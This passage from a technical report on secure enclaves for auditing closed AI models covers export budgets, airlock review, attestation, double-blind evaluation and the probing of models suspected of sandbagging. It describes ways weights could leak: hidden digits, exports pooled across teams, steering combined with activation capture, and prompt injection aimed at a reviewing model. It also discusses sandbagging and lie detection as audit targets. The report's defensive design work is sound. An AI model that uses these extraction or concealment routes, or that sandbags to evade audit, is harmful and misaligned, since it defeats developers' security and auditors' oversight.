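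RAND's argument fits companies that gain a lot from a better model and lose only an account when a provider catches them. It doesn't fit a handful of identified researchers well, because they can't replace a banned account and would risk their access and probably their careers. They would gain only 10,000 answers, which a rival could buy more cheaply from a reseller if the model is on public sale. A distiller would want the enclave only for what the public can't buy, such as raw reasoning, unreleased models and versions without safety training, so strict budgets make most sense for those.

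Like any contract, the ban does little against a spy or an intruder with a stolen account. RAND's argument also applies fully again once a team publishes its transcripts, because any company can then train on them, including companies that never signed the agreement. The ban protects transcripts only while they stay within the team, so the developer should set the export budget as if rivals will read everything the team intends to publish.

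### What a smaller budget costs an audit

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used simulated audits to measure how much auditors lose with fewer queries, less access to a model's internals or a smaller probe. The loss depended heavily on what the auditor wanted to know.

One audit estimated how differently a small classifier treated two groups of people, and the number of queries affected the error most. With reasonably large probes, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the groups' average predictions can differ by at most 1. Seeing inside the classifier reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the auditor can estimate the difference from the outputs alone, given enough of them.

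In another audit, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the final yes-or-no answer did no better than guessing, however many queries they had. Auditors with access to the classifier's internals could detect the swaps, and more queries improved detection, up to about 100 per classifier.

The test closest to the sandbagging team's work was lie detection in four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts but no access to any hidden layer. It was 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and the activations of one layer near the output, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and those activations.

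A developer worried about distillation can therefore let the research team train its probe on activations inside the enclave, in exchange for the team exporting far fewer transcripts. The team then needs to export only the probe or its scores, and a rival can't use either to train a student model of much value.

More transcripts of the same kind are also of limited use. When Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on kinds of lies missing from the training data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most transcripts. For probes that used hidden layers, adding training transcripts made the drop slightly worse on average. A team with a budget of 3,000 transcripts would do better to cover several kinds of deception than just one.

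How well transcripts substitute for access to hidden layers also varies between models. Probes using only the text of the replies reached 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral's model. Mistral's was also the only model where more transcripts could make up for the missing hidden layers. A developer that sets one budget for all its models may leave auditors with plenty of evidence about one and too little about another.

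## Reviewing outputs before release

Data caps and query budgets limit how much data leaves an enclave, but they don't check what the data contains. A one-line note that gives the model's hidden dimension fits within any of them. Someone has to look at each export to catch such a note, so the enclave holds outgoing files in an airlock until a reviewer approves, changes or refuses them.

### One file's route through the airlock

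Suppose the sandbagging team wants to export a table of its probe's accuracy at each of the model's 80 layers on ten test sets, which comes to 800 numbers. A researcher moves the file into the airlock and fills in a request, describing the file, naming the script and model version that produced it, and listing who will see it. The researcher also explains which finding the table supports and why a smaller export wouldn't do, so that reviewers can weigh the table's value against the risk of releasing it.

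Software then runs the checks that need no judgement:

- **File type.** It accepts only plain text, simple tables and flat images, because spreadsheets and word-processor files can contain hidden sheets, comments and earlier versions.
- **Size.** It compares the file with its description. A table of 800 accuracies should take up about 5 kB, so a 5 MB file needs an explanation.
- **Entropy.** It measures how unpredictable the file's characters are.
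- **Numeric precision.** It looks for more digits than the measurement can justify.
- **Running total.** It adds the file to everything the project has already exported and compares the sum with the information budget.

If character *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of the file, the entropy per character is

*H* = −Σᵢ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Ordinary English text has an entropy of a little over 4 bits per byte, while encrypted or compressed data has nearly 8, so a transcript with very high entropy is suspicious. But probe coefficients also look close to random, so reviewers can't use entropy to distinguish a real probe from a piece of the weights.

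The precision check is more useful for tables. If each test set has 1,000 questions, an accuracy can take only 1,001 different values, which requires about 10 bits. Software usually stores it with 53 bits of precision. The other 43 bits add nothing to the result, and across the whole table they could hold 4.3 kB of unrelated data. Rounding every accuracy to three decimal places removes those extra bits and keeps the full result.

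One or two reviewers then read the file alongside the request. They can approve it, ask for a changed version or refuse it with a written reason. The enclave releases exactly the file they approved and logs the request, the decision, the reviewers' names and a copy of the file. *E-Research Institutional Cloud Architecture (ERICA)* describes a similar system for confidential research data. The researcher declares that the files don't identify anyone, a "Project Controller" approves them, and the system archives a full copy of every export.

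If reviewers refuse an export, the researcher can submit a safer version or appeal, ideally to someone who took no part in the first decision. The access agreement should list the permitted grounds for refusal, such as that the output would reveal weights or dangerous instructions. Otherwise the developer could use the airlock to hold back unwelcome findings.

### Rules and judgement in research data services

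Services that let researchers analyse health records and other confidential data have reviewed outputs for decades. In Britain these services are called trusted research environments. A table can identify someone without naming them. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, by Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues, gives the example of a table showing that a single female accountant from Cornwall has died of a new Covid variant.

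A service can apply a fixed rule, such as refusing every table that reports on fewer than a set number of people. This is quick and treats everyone alike, but it also blocks tables about small groups even when they reveal nothing sensitive. Other services judge each case. *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, describes software that supports this approach. The software applies the rule automatically, flags the cells that break it, and lets the researcher request an exception, which a person approves or refuses.

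Services also save effort by sorting outputs into types. Ritchie and colleagues explain that regression coefficients are "safe statistics", which need minimal checks because each coefficient summarises many people. Frequency tables are "unsafe", so staff check every one. The SACRO project's guide extends this idea by grouping outputs with the same weaknesses, so a pie chart gets the same checks as a frequency table. An enclave could similarly release average scores on large test sets after only automatic checks, and send a reviewer anything with one number per hidden dimension.

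Organisations differ in who checks outputs. According to *SACRO*, from DARE UK, the British research programme that funded the project, two expert staff typically check each output. ERICA relies on one Project Controller, whom the project's own chief investigator usually appoints. *The challenges of replication* compares two English health-data services. One required another analyst to check outputs but had no technical way to enforce this, while NHS England used an independent team. An enclave needs independent reviewers and technical enforcement, because a colleague's check gives no protection if that colleague is involved in the theft.

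A second reviewer helps only by catching what the first one misses. If each reviewer misses 10% of harmful exports and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both. If they have the same training and blind spots, the figure could stay close to 10%. A sensible pair is therefore a security specialist and someone who knows what a vector of activations can reveal. The draft security standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires two people to authorise sensitive operations on protected models, and the US government guidance it builds on suggests rotating these duties to make collusion harder.

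There is little public evidence on turnaround times or error rates. DARE UK describes checking as a significant expense and a bottleneck, and has been surveying researchers about how long they wait. A developer can measure its reviewers' error rate by planting exports with known flaws. Even if the reviewers catch all 100 planted files, the true miss rate could be as high as 3%.

### Trained models leaving health-data environments

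The closest precedent for an enclave's harder cases is a researcher's request to export a model trained on patient records. Like an adapter, the model is a large set of numbers that a reviewer can't interpret by reading. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes environments where researchers could train models but not export them, which prevented others from reproducing the results.

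The British project GRAIMATTER looked for an alternative to refusing every model. Jefferson (2022), in *GRAIMatter*, outlined recommendations on technical and legal controls, software for measuring the risk, and training for staff and researchers. The *GRAIMATTER Green Paper* (2022) presented these as a starting point that needed testing in practice. Smith, Preen and colleagues then built SACRO-ML, a set of tools that checks a model before and after training.

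Before training, SACRO-ML warns researchers about risky settings. A decision tree, for example, sorts patients into groups through a series of questions, and common software allows a group to contain just one patient. The service can require larger groups by setting a minimum size in a file that researchers can't edit. The tools also detect when someone changes a setting later without retraining the model.

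After a model is trained, SACRO-ML runs attacks on it. One of these, membership inference, tries to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training data. In the worst-case version, SACRO-ML trains the attacking program on the model's outputs for people whose records are already known to be in or out of the training data, which is more information than a real attacker would have. The aim is to estimate an upper limit on the risk, because nobody can control which new attacks people will try after the model's release.

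Another attack removes one fact from a patient's record and tries every possible value to see which makes the model most confident. The tools divide the attack's success rate for patients in the training data by its success rate for other patients. If the attack correctly fills in smoking status for 30% of the training patients and 20% of the others, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 means that the model reveals something about its training patients beyond the general patterns it learned.

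The tools produce a report, and staff decide what to release. Some models are poor candidates for release from the start. Support vector machines, a common kind of classifier, store some of their training records inside the model, as Ritchie and colleagues point out. For models based on decision trees, Smith, Albashir and colleagues report that they can predict with high accuracy which configurations are unnecessarily risky. The risk was only weakly related to how well the model performed, so a service can often refuse a risky version and ask for a safer one without much harm to the research. The team could not yet give equally sound advice about more complex models.

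If review starts only at the export request, the researcher may have to train the model again. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models*, by Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, proposes six phases for managing the risk of releasing a model, starting with project design. A team in an enclave could likewise agree on what it will export before it starts work.

### Why weights need different tests

A health-data service has failed if it exposes one patient, however low the average risk, so Smith, Preen and colleagues object to privacy tests that report only averages. With model weights, the harm depends on the total amount exported. A thief gains nothing from one weight and almost nothing from a thousand, so no rule like a minimum group size can identify the harmful export. Architecture and trade secrets are more like patient records, because a single number or sentence can reveal them. Reviewers can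 look for those the way a health-data service looks for an identifiable patient.

Reviewers also have to take deliberate concealment more seriously than most health-data services do. Ritchie and colleagues argue that researchers have virtually no reason to hide records in ordinary statistical outputs, since they can already see the records. People who send in programs and get back only results have more reason to try. A researcher in an enclave holding model weights is closer to their situation, and the weights could be worth a great deal of money to a rival.

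The practice of attacking an export before releasing it carries over well, because the developer can compare the export with the real weights. Before the developer approves a file of probes, software could measure the cosine similarity between each probe and every row and column of the same length in the model. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Unrelated vectors of 8,192 numbers typically score within about 0.01 of zero, so a row of weights labelled as a probe would stand out. Checking each probe is quick, taking roughly one or two multiplications per weight. The check would miss rows that a researcher had scrambled first.

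### Reviewing the package from a probing study

Suppose the sandbagging team has finished and submits five items. The developer keeps the number of layers and the hidden dimension secret.

| Item | Decision | What leaves | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy table | Approve with changes | Accuracy at 21 relative depths, to three decimal places | Results for exact layers |
| Accuracy-by-layer plot | Replace | A flat image drawn from the same 21 depths | Fine detail |
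| Probe vector | Refuse | An identifier for the stored probe, and its score for each transcript | The ability to study the probe outside |
| 200 transcripts | Approve most | Full text, with the developer's hidden instructions blacked out | Any dangerous transcripts |
| Analysis code | Approve with changes | Plain text, without internal names and settings | The exact configuration |

With one row per layer, the accuracy table would reveal the number of layers as clearly as the plot. The team can convert layer *ℓ* of *L* into a relative depth of (*ℓ* − 1)/(*L* − 1) and report interpolated accuracies at 0%, 5%, 10% and so on. In an 80-layer model, a depth of 40% is six tenths of the way from layer 32 to layer 33. If the probe's accuracy is 0.900 at layer 32 and 0.920 at layer 33, the table gives 0.912.

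The enclave's software should draw a new image from the 21 values instead of just removing the markers from the original plot. Even without markers, the original line bends at each layer, and some image formats store the coordinates of every point. Readers of the new plot can still see that the probe works best about 40% of the way through the model.

The probe is a vector whose length would reveal the model's hidden dimension, and few readers could use it without the model's activations. The probe's scores are more useful to readers, who can use them to recalculate the accuracy or try a different threshold. If the developer has already published the hidden dimension, the reviewers should approve the vector once it has passed the comparison with the weights.

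The transcripts take the most work to review. At 2,000 tokens each, they contain about 300,000 words, which would take 20 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Software can search them for hidden instructions, internal names and dangerous subjects, so reviewers read only the flagged passages and a random sample of the rest. If the search misses a secret that appears in five transcripts, a reviewer who reads 20 at random has a 41% chance of seeing it. If two reviewers each read a different 20, the chance that at least one sees it rises to 68%, but neither checks the other's work.

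Suppose 12 of the 200 transcripts contain working instructions for a cyberattack. Those 12 stay in the enclave under reference numbers, and trusted readers can ask to see them there. The team should state in its paper that 12 transcripts are missing. Otherwise readers would mistake the remaining 188 for the full sample, even though transcripts about dangerous skills may show sandbagging most clearly.

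The code is short enough to read, but scripts often contain the number of layers, the model's internal name or the location of its files. The team can move these details into a settings file that stays inside the enclave. Programming notebooks also save earlier results next to the code, so the team should clear those results first. Checking the text of the code is separate from deciding whether to let it run.

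Reviewers should decide on each item separately, so the team can have its table and plot within a day while the transcripts are still under review. The whole package is under 2 MB, well within the strict project budget of 25 MB.

### Exports that are harmless only on their own

Research data services have long known that two tables that are safe separately can reveal information about a person when combined. If one table gives the average salary of 20 employees as £40,000 and another gives the average for 19 of them as £39,000, the employee left out of the second table earns £59,000, the difference between the totals of £800,000 and £741,000. Ritchie and colleagues call this differencing.

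Model exports combine in a similar way. Suppose 40 teams each export 205 pairs of input and output activations for the same weight matrix. Each export is 6.7 MB, about a quarter of one project's export budget. Together the teams have 8,200 pairs, enough to solve for a matrix with 8,192 inputs. A reviewer who saw only one of the requests would have no reason to object.

In their risk matrix, Hurel and colleagues rate this kind of cumulative extraction as a medium risk even for people who can only query a model over a long period. Thiergart and colleagues describe a related problem inside AI chips, where someone could combine individually authorised operations to get data out. They note that current hardware has no mechanism to prevent this.

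The developer has to search the export log as a whole, but comparing every combination of files soon becomes impractical. A log of 1,000 exports contains about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. It is easier to keep a running count for each weight matrix. The log records the model version, the layer, the exact point within the layer and the number of vectors in each export. Software adds up the vectors from all teams and blocks further exports once the total reaches, say, a tenth of the number needed to solve for the matrix. This works even if the developer doesn't know which teams are colluding. A separate search can look for near-copies of earlier tables, because the differences between two tables might reveal data that neither shows alone.

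Shared limits can also be unfair to honest teams. The first to apply may use up an allowance that another team needs later, so the developer should reserve a share for each project. A refusal could also reveal to one team what another has been studying, unless the reviewers cite only the general limit. The log needs strong protection too, because it holds a copy of every export and an attacker who gained access could take them all at once.

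### RUSI's controls and who is responsible

Hurel and colleagues recommend the following controls. They assign all the technical controls to developers, and the contractual and procedural ones jointly to developers and evaluators, except for the procedural control marked in the table.

| Risk | Technical | Procedural | Contractual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Enclaves, watermarked outputs, no-export environments | Session logging and review, staff screening, rules for storing transcripts | Protection of intellectual property, destruction of data |
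| Capability reconstruction | Separated systems, interfaces limited to the task | Need-to-know approval, review of query patterns (developer only) | Non-compete clauses, ban on logging data for distillation |
| Jailbreak | Isolated fine-tuning | Coordinated disclosure, limited testing periods | Responsible disclosure |
| Weaponisation | Access tiers based on clearance or task | Vetting, coordinated disclosure | Deadline for reporting dangerous capabilities, legal protection for good-faith research |
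| Accidental exposure | Enclaves, tools that detect data leaks | Training, plans for unexpected discoveries | Incident notification, joint security standards |
| Credential compromise | Multi-factor login, hardware keys, minimal permissions | Training, monitoring for unusual activity | Breach notification, security assessment before access |
| Access persistence | Automatic expiry | Regular access checks, offboarding | End dates, identification of dormant accounts |

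The table has no row for model manipulation, although it is one of the report's seven risk categories. None of the controls is the evaluator's responsibility alone, even though evaluators store the transcripts after release. Where both sides share a duty, the access agreement should name the person who carries it out, or each side may assume the other is doing it.

Session review and query pattern review are the controls closest to an airlock, but neither requires anyone to approve a file before it leaves the enclave. A literal no-export environment would also block the research results, so a workable version would block every way out except the airlock.

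### What reviewers can't see

Health-data reviewers developed their methods for outputs that people can read. *Disclosure control of machine learning models from trusted research environments (TRE)* reports that review services typically have no experience with any other kind. An unreadable file can contain training data that a reviewer would not see. Ritchie and colleagues saved a simple regression model in two formats and found that the readable version contained all four observations used to train it. A reviewer who opened the binary version would have seen only meaningless characters.

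Asking for a readable format solves that problem for small files but not for files as large as an adapter, which reviewers should refuse by default.

Text that reads normally can also hide data in its wording. Thiergart and colleagues recommend monitoring for this, but a reviewer who reads every word may still notice nothing. Controlling how the file is made helps more. If the enclave's own software generates the transcripts, the rerun check tested by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues could limit hidden data to about 8 kB in 1.6 MB of transcripts. The check doesn't work on a report that a researcher wrote, because no computation can reproduce it.

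Reading rooms avoid some exports by bringing readers to the evidence. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish proposed them after a model leaked from the French company Mistral in January 2024, reportedly through an employee of another company that had received a copy. Evaluators would hand in their phones and work in a guarded room, and could take out little beyond what they remembered. An enclave could show the 12 withheld transcripts to outside experts in such a room. Volkov and colleagues left open whether working this way would slow people down by 20% or by a factor of ten. Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site evaluation but considered it not yet feasible.

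### Staff, delay and automated review

If 50 teams each submitted a package like this every month, and two reviewers read every transcript in full, the reading alone would take 2,000 hours a month, or 12 to 13 full-time staff. Reading a tenth of the transcripts would take little more than one person. A five-day review would also use up a quarter of the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues propose as a minimum for the lowest level of access. The agreement can set a deadline after which an unfinished review goes to a senior reviewer, but missing the deadline should never release a file automatically.

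The evidence for automated review is encouraging but limited. Grampian Data Safe Haven, a Scottish health-data service, ran the SACRO software on outputs from past projects and concluded that it was as accurate as a human checker. The published account by Smith, Albashir and colleagues gives no figures, and software that matches human checkers may miss the same problems they do. The test covered only statistical outputs with well-understood rules, which would be the easiest part of an enclave's workload.

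Automation in the SACRO project is meant to support staff without replacing them. With help from members of the public, the project drew up a *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023), which sets out eight principles that Britain's Office for National Statistics and several other organisations have agreed to adopt.

A language model could read the 300,000 words of transcripts in minutes and flag passages for a person to check. But a team that studies jailbreaks will submit transcripts full of text designed to manipulate language models, and some of it might work on the reviewing model. Thiergart and colleagues warn of similar attacks on automated code review, and consider the best current defences too weak against sophisticated attackers. The reviewing model should therefore be able to block a file but not approve its release. It also shouldn't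 be the model under study, because a model suspected of sandbagging would then help decide which evidence of sandbagging leaves the enclave.

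## Approving the computation in advance

A reviewer can't tell where the numbers in a file of probe coefficients came from, but can read the program that produced them. In some enclaves, the developer and the researchers therefore agree on the code before it runs. The enclave runs only that code, and only the outputs declared in the code can leave.

Trask and colleagues explain the idea with the millionaires' problem, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without telling each other how much they have. They agree on a short program that takes both bank balances, names the richer person, deletes everything and shuts down. Each sends in a balance only after checking that the enclave is running that program.

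The sandbagging team could submit a program that gives the model agreed test questions, applies a probe at 21 relative depths and prints 21 accuracies to three decimal places. Each accuracy holds about 10 bits, so the output holds about 210 bits. If separate software checks that the output has exactly this form, the program can't leak more than about 210 bits through it in one run, even if the reviewers miss that the program is malicious.

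### Checking which program is running

Both sides need proof that the enclave is running the code they approved, and the chip provides it through attestation. Each chip derives a signing key from secret numbers the manufacturer built into it, and the manufacturer vouches for that key with a public certificate. As the software loads, the enclave records a hash, or short fingerprint, of each layer, and the chip signs the result. Each party compares the fingerprints with those of the software it approved and sends in its secrets only if they match. Ideally, anyone can also rebuild the software from public code and get the same fingerprints. Otherwise, a match shows that the software is unchanged but doesn't show what it does.

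The signature doesn't show that the software is safe. An enclave that left remote login open could pass attestation, and an administrator could then log in and change the code. The parties also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that current systems typically give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and aren't practical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

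### The double-blind test of Gemini

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August 2026 a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in which outside evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the evaluators' prompts. Evaluators want to hide prompts because a developer that has seen them might train on them, deliberately or by accident, and inflate later scores. One evaluator, the non-profit AI evaluation institute AVERI, used prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm from a reserve that no model had processed. The other, Singapore's AI safety institute, used its own private prompts on harmful content.

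Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in these steps:

1. One party starts the enclave on a cloud service. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. Both parties check the attestation.
3. If they need to fit their code together, each can upload a mock model or mock prompts in the right format, so that the other can write and test its code.
4. Each party uploads its real model or prompts together with its code, and may black out confidential passages.
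5. Each party reads the other's code and approves or rejects it.
6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever party or parties they chose.

In this design, the developer can black out parts of the code, but the hidden parts may call only functions on an agreed allow-list. Software checks that they call nothing else. The list can include a function that adds two tables of numbers, but not one that opens a network connection. Much of what's secret in a model's code is how it combines ordinary operations like addition, so the developer can hide the combination and still show that the hidden code doesn't send the prompts anywhere.

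Approving the computation in advance protects the evaluator's prompts better than the developer's weights. The evaluator normally receives the result, so hidden code in the evaluator's program could steal weights without a network connection by using permitted arithmetic to copy them into the result. The developer therefore also has to limit what the evaluator's code can access. In this test, Google's own server program ran the model inside the enclave and communicated over a local connection, so the evaluators' code could presumably send prompts and receive answers without access to the weights.

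Another way to avoid mutual redactions is to have a third party read the code. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), which presents a prototype on Amazon's cloud enclaves, auditors share their code and data only with regulators. That works if both sides trust the regulator to keep secrets and to understand the code.

### Weaknesses that its developers report

Trask and colleagues report that the test fell short of the design. Some of Google's proprietary functions stayed in because running the model with only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering. As a result, nobody could inspect all the code or restrict it to the allow-list, which AVERI knew and accepted. The enclave's operating system is open source and an external check covers its build process, but outsiders couldn't build an identical copy because each build includes private signing keys. Finally, Google's services signed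 and verified the attestation report.

All three weaknesses put the evaluators' prompts at more risk than Google's weights. The usual argument for an enclave is that a cloud provider would need the chip manufacturer's help to cheat. Here the cloud provider was Google, the company the evaluators were hiding their prompts from, so any extra trust in Google worked against the main purpose of the test. For a developer worried about its weights, the setup was better than an enclave on somebody else's machines.

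### Scores or full answers

A diagram in the paper shows only aggregate metrics leaving the enclave. But in the experiment as described, AVERI decrypted the outputs and its staff evaluated them, so the model's full answers apparently reached people outside the enclave.

For export control, releasing a model's answers is very different from releasing only the number of failures. If a test had 1,000 prompts and answers of 500 tokens each, the answers would come to about 2 MB of text, while the number of failures in each of a dozen hazard categories would fit in about 15 bytes. Only the text would be much use for distillation. Google had little to lose in this case, because it sells access to the model and any customer can collect answers. Answers from an unreleased model without safety training would be a serious export.

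Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software. This means Google couldn't have held the answers in an airlock for review, and its last chance to control the export was when it approved the code. A developer in this position should write limits into the code, such as a maximum number and length of answers. The parties could also run a grading model inside the enclave and release only the scores, but then the evaluators couldn't check the grader for mistakes.

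The published description of the test may reveal something about the model. Trask and colleagues report using a single H100 chip with 80 GB of memory. Unless part of the model sat in the host computer's memory, its weights took up less than 80 GB, so at 16 bits each there were fewer than 40 billion. Google may not mind revealing this, but McCann-Sayles and Verma point out that even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive. An attestation report that both sides can check has to describe the machine, so the developer should treat the choice of machine as part of what it discloses.

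### Opening up the model's internals

Researchers can send prompts and grade answers without access to activations. For work that requires this access, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an interface that would return measurements but not weights. The version by Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has four functions. One of them, expert-routing analysis, applies to models that split some of their layers into many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them.

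The table lists the main question each function raises for whoever approves the code. The questions follow from the attacks in earlier sections, not from the proposal.

| Function | What the researcher's code gets | What to check before approval |
|---|---|---|
| Activation capture | Activations at chosen points in the model | Do any two points lie on either side of one weight matrix? |
| Steering | The model's behaviour after the code adds a vector to its activations | Can the code also capture activations immediately afterwards? |
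| Expert-routing analysis | Which experts handle each token | Would the output reveal how many experts there are? |
| Input gradients | How strongly each part of the input affects the output | Does the full gradient leave, or only a score for each token? |

Functions that look harmless separately can expose weights when combined. If the researcher's code can add a vector to a layer's input and capture the layer's output with and without that vector, it can recover the weight matrix one column at a time, even though the interface never returns a weight. The developer can prevent this by offering both functions only between whole layers, where a change passes through many operations before the code can measure it.

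Besides the interface that limits what the evaluator's code can see, the proposal includes a "governed egress pipeline" to control what leaves the enclave. The pipeline is meant to bound how much of the model anyone could extract. The developer could use it to enforce a project's information budget and the running count for each weight matrix. The proposal describes three ways to deploy the system, which divide trust differently between the parties, in the hope that at least one will suit a reluctant developer.

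The supporting parts exist, but no one has built the complete system yet. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes the encrypted hardware as ready for use, but not the interface. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company supplied the platform, report that Pour Demain ran an open-source interpretability tool from the UK's AI Security Institute on the open model GLM-5.1 inside an enclave, and demonstrated the layer that controls access. That test involved no developer's secret weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the same gap across the field between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those that have been implemented.

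Speed is a smaller obstacle. Encryption slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7% in ordinary use and by 33.4% with the interpretability tool. A graphics chip normally replays a recorded sequence of instructions for each token, but the tool can't copy activations during a replay. So when the tool is in use, the computer has to send the instructions one at a time, and each exchange crosses an encrypted link.

Those percentages don't include the slowdown from giving up the recordings, which occurs even without encryption. McCann-Sayles and Verma report another test in which the same work took 0.445 seconds normally and 2.168 seconds, almost five times as long, with both the tool and encryption. They suggest that running only the monitored layers step by step would recover some of the lost time.

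### Work that nobody can script beforehand

Researchers rarely know at the start which code they will need. Someone fine-tuning a model, for example, watches the error fall, changes the settings and looks at examples that went wrong. Attestation covers the software at launch and can't verify commands typed later. This casts doubt on Trask and colleagues' hope that an enclave would stop at once if a model tampered with its own test environment, because the launch fingerprint wouldn't change and something else would have to detect the tampering.

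*INTCC* (Bing, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) divides the enclave into two parts. Researchers can type whatever they like in the first part, which never holds the protected data. The second holds the data, does the computing and runs only attested software. When a command produces something sensitive, the researcher receives a handle, a random identifier that can stand for the result in later commands without revealing its contents.

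The sandbagging team might begin a session by asking to record activations at one layer, and get a handle back. The team passes that handle to a command that trains a probe and gets a second handle. It then asks for the probe's accuracy and gets a number, because the developer has approved a function that releases accuracies.

The system attaches one of five sensitivity labels to every object. A result takes the highest label among its inputs, and only objects with the lowest label can leave as actual values. To lower a label, the researcher must use a declassification function that the data's owner has approved. One function removes names and other personal details from text, and another adds random noise to a statistic.

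Bing and colleagues designed this for owners of confidential data, such as medical records, and it would work differently for model weights. A statistic about hospital patients may draw on some sensitive columns and not others, so the labels separate the two. But almost everything a language model produces depends on its weights. Under the highest-label rule, even a single word of its output would have to stay in the enclave, so the list of declassification functions would alone determine what researchers could export. The developer would also need new functions, because adding enough noise to hide one patient in an average does not establish how much the average reveals about a weight matrix.

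The test results are encouraging for the handles but more mixed for the functions. The system blocked every attempt to print protected data, save it to a file or send it over the network, and it slowed fine-tuning by less than 5%. With noise added, it reported that 90% of the texts in a dataset were at most 1,556 tokens long. The true figure was 1,539, close enough that a researcher would choose the same settings. The function that removes personal details found about 96% of them overall but only 86% of references to times. A filter that misses that many would do a poor job of protecting confidential instructions that appear in a few transcripts.

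At the end of a session, the enclave also produces a cryptographic proof that every command followed the rules, without revealing the researcher's code. Generating the proof took about nine seconds in the tests, which Bing and colleagues consider too slow for frequent checks. They acknowledge that their guarantees don't cover covert channels, such as the time an operation takes.

### Choosing which values come back

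Interpretability researchers already work remotely in a similar way. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an American academic service, runs large open models on its own servers. Researchers use the NNsight programming library to write code that reads or changes a model's activations, and they mark the values they want returned. Everything else stays on the server. This spares them from buying expensive hardware and downloading activations they don't need.

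NDIF can let its users choose which values to export because anyone can download the weights of an open model. With a closed model, researchers could still mark the values they want, but the enclave would return only those that come from an approved function and fit within the budget. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues suggested using NNsight to let outsiders propose an audit without learning certain details of a model's architecture. Their 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had exposed the full architecture, which did no harm because the model, GPT-2, was already public.

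### What approved code can still reveal

An approved function can be harmless with one input and revealing with another. For example, a function that averages activations reveals little about any one of them when given 10,000, but returns the activation itself when given only one. Approval therefore has to cover the inputs as well, for instance by fixing the test set or setting a minimum number of values to average. Reviewers also have to read the code's dependencies. The 2024 pilot let researchers import outside packages, and a short script can bring in many thousands of lines that neither side wrote.

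Researchers learn more from each answer when they can use it to choose the next question. Suppose an approved function returns only whether a secret score from 0 to 999 is above a number the researcher picks. If the questions must be fixed in advance, identifying any possible score takes 999 questions, but a researcher who can halve the remaining range each time needs at most ten. Extraction attacks that search for a boundary or a logit use the same method.

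The information budget still holds, because ten yes-or-no answers carry at most ten bits however cleverly the researcher chose the questions. But judging that each question is harmless by itself is not enough. The developer has to count the answers across the whole project and, if the code can use secret data to choose its next step, count that choice too. For example, if a script runs a second analysis only when a hidden score exceeds 900, anyone who sees that the second analysis ran learns that the score is above 900.

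The developer can also learn about the researchers from the order of their questions. If the sandbagging team finishes a general test and immediately submits code for 5,000 cybersecurity questions, the developer can guess what the first test found. Evaluators who need to keep their suspicions private could submit several follow-up programs at the start and let the enclave choose among them, without showing the developer which one ran.

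Repeated approval also takes a lot of time. In the 2024 pilot, agreeing on and running one small evaluation took 28 minutes, with five rows of test data and everybody on the same call. Moving the files and running the code took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. At the same rate, a project that revised its code 50 times would spend about 23 hours on approvals, and more substantial code would take longer to read. In 2026, Trask and colleagues still named legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

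A team can avoid many of these rounds by developing its method on an open model and submitting only the finished program. The team can use a mock model to check that the code runs and an open model to check that the method can work, but neither will reveal the closed model's quirks. In the contest run by Taylor and colleagues, probes raised false alarms over double negatives. A program that declared 21 accuracies as its only output would have reported a poor score without the reason for it, and the team would have had to read transcripts to find out. The access agreement should therefore reserve part of the information budget for unplanned results, which would go through the airlock for review.

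## Checking findings made inside an enclave

Suppose the sandbagging team publishes that its probe is right 91.2% of the time at 40% of the model's depth. The enclave still holds the activations behind that figure, the probe and 12 of the transcripts, so readers can't recalculate the figure. They may wonder whether the team's program produced it on the stated model, whether someone else would get the same result by rerunning the program, and whether such probes work on other models. A team can have excellent evidence on one of these points and none on the others.

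### Signing a result

An enclave's attestation shows which software it loaded. To support a published number, the enclave also has to sign the number together with everything that went into it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a design for such a record, meant for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. The agency keeps the model and the scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor proposals to them, but a rejected applicant may want proof that the agency used the versions it declared.

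The record consists mainly of hashes, or fingerprints, of files. The table applies its main parts to the sandbagging study.

| Part of the record | In the sandbagging study | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the original application | Hash of the test questions and their labels | The test matches the one registered beforehand |
| Measurement of the model, rules and software | Hashes of the weights, the probe and the program | The approved versions ran |
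| The output and its hash | The 21 accuracies | Nobody edited them after the run |
| Timestamp from an outside authority | The same | The run took place before any dispute |
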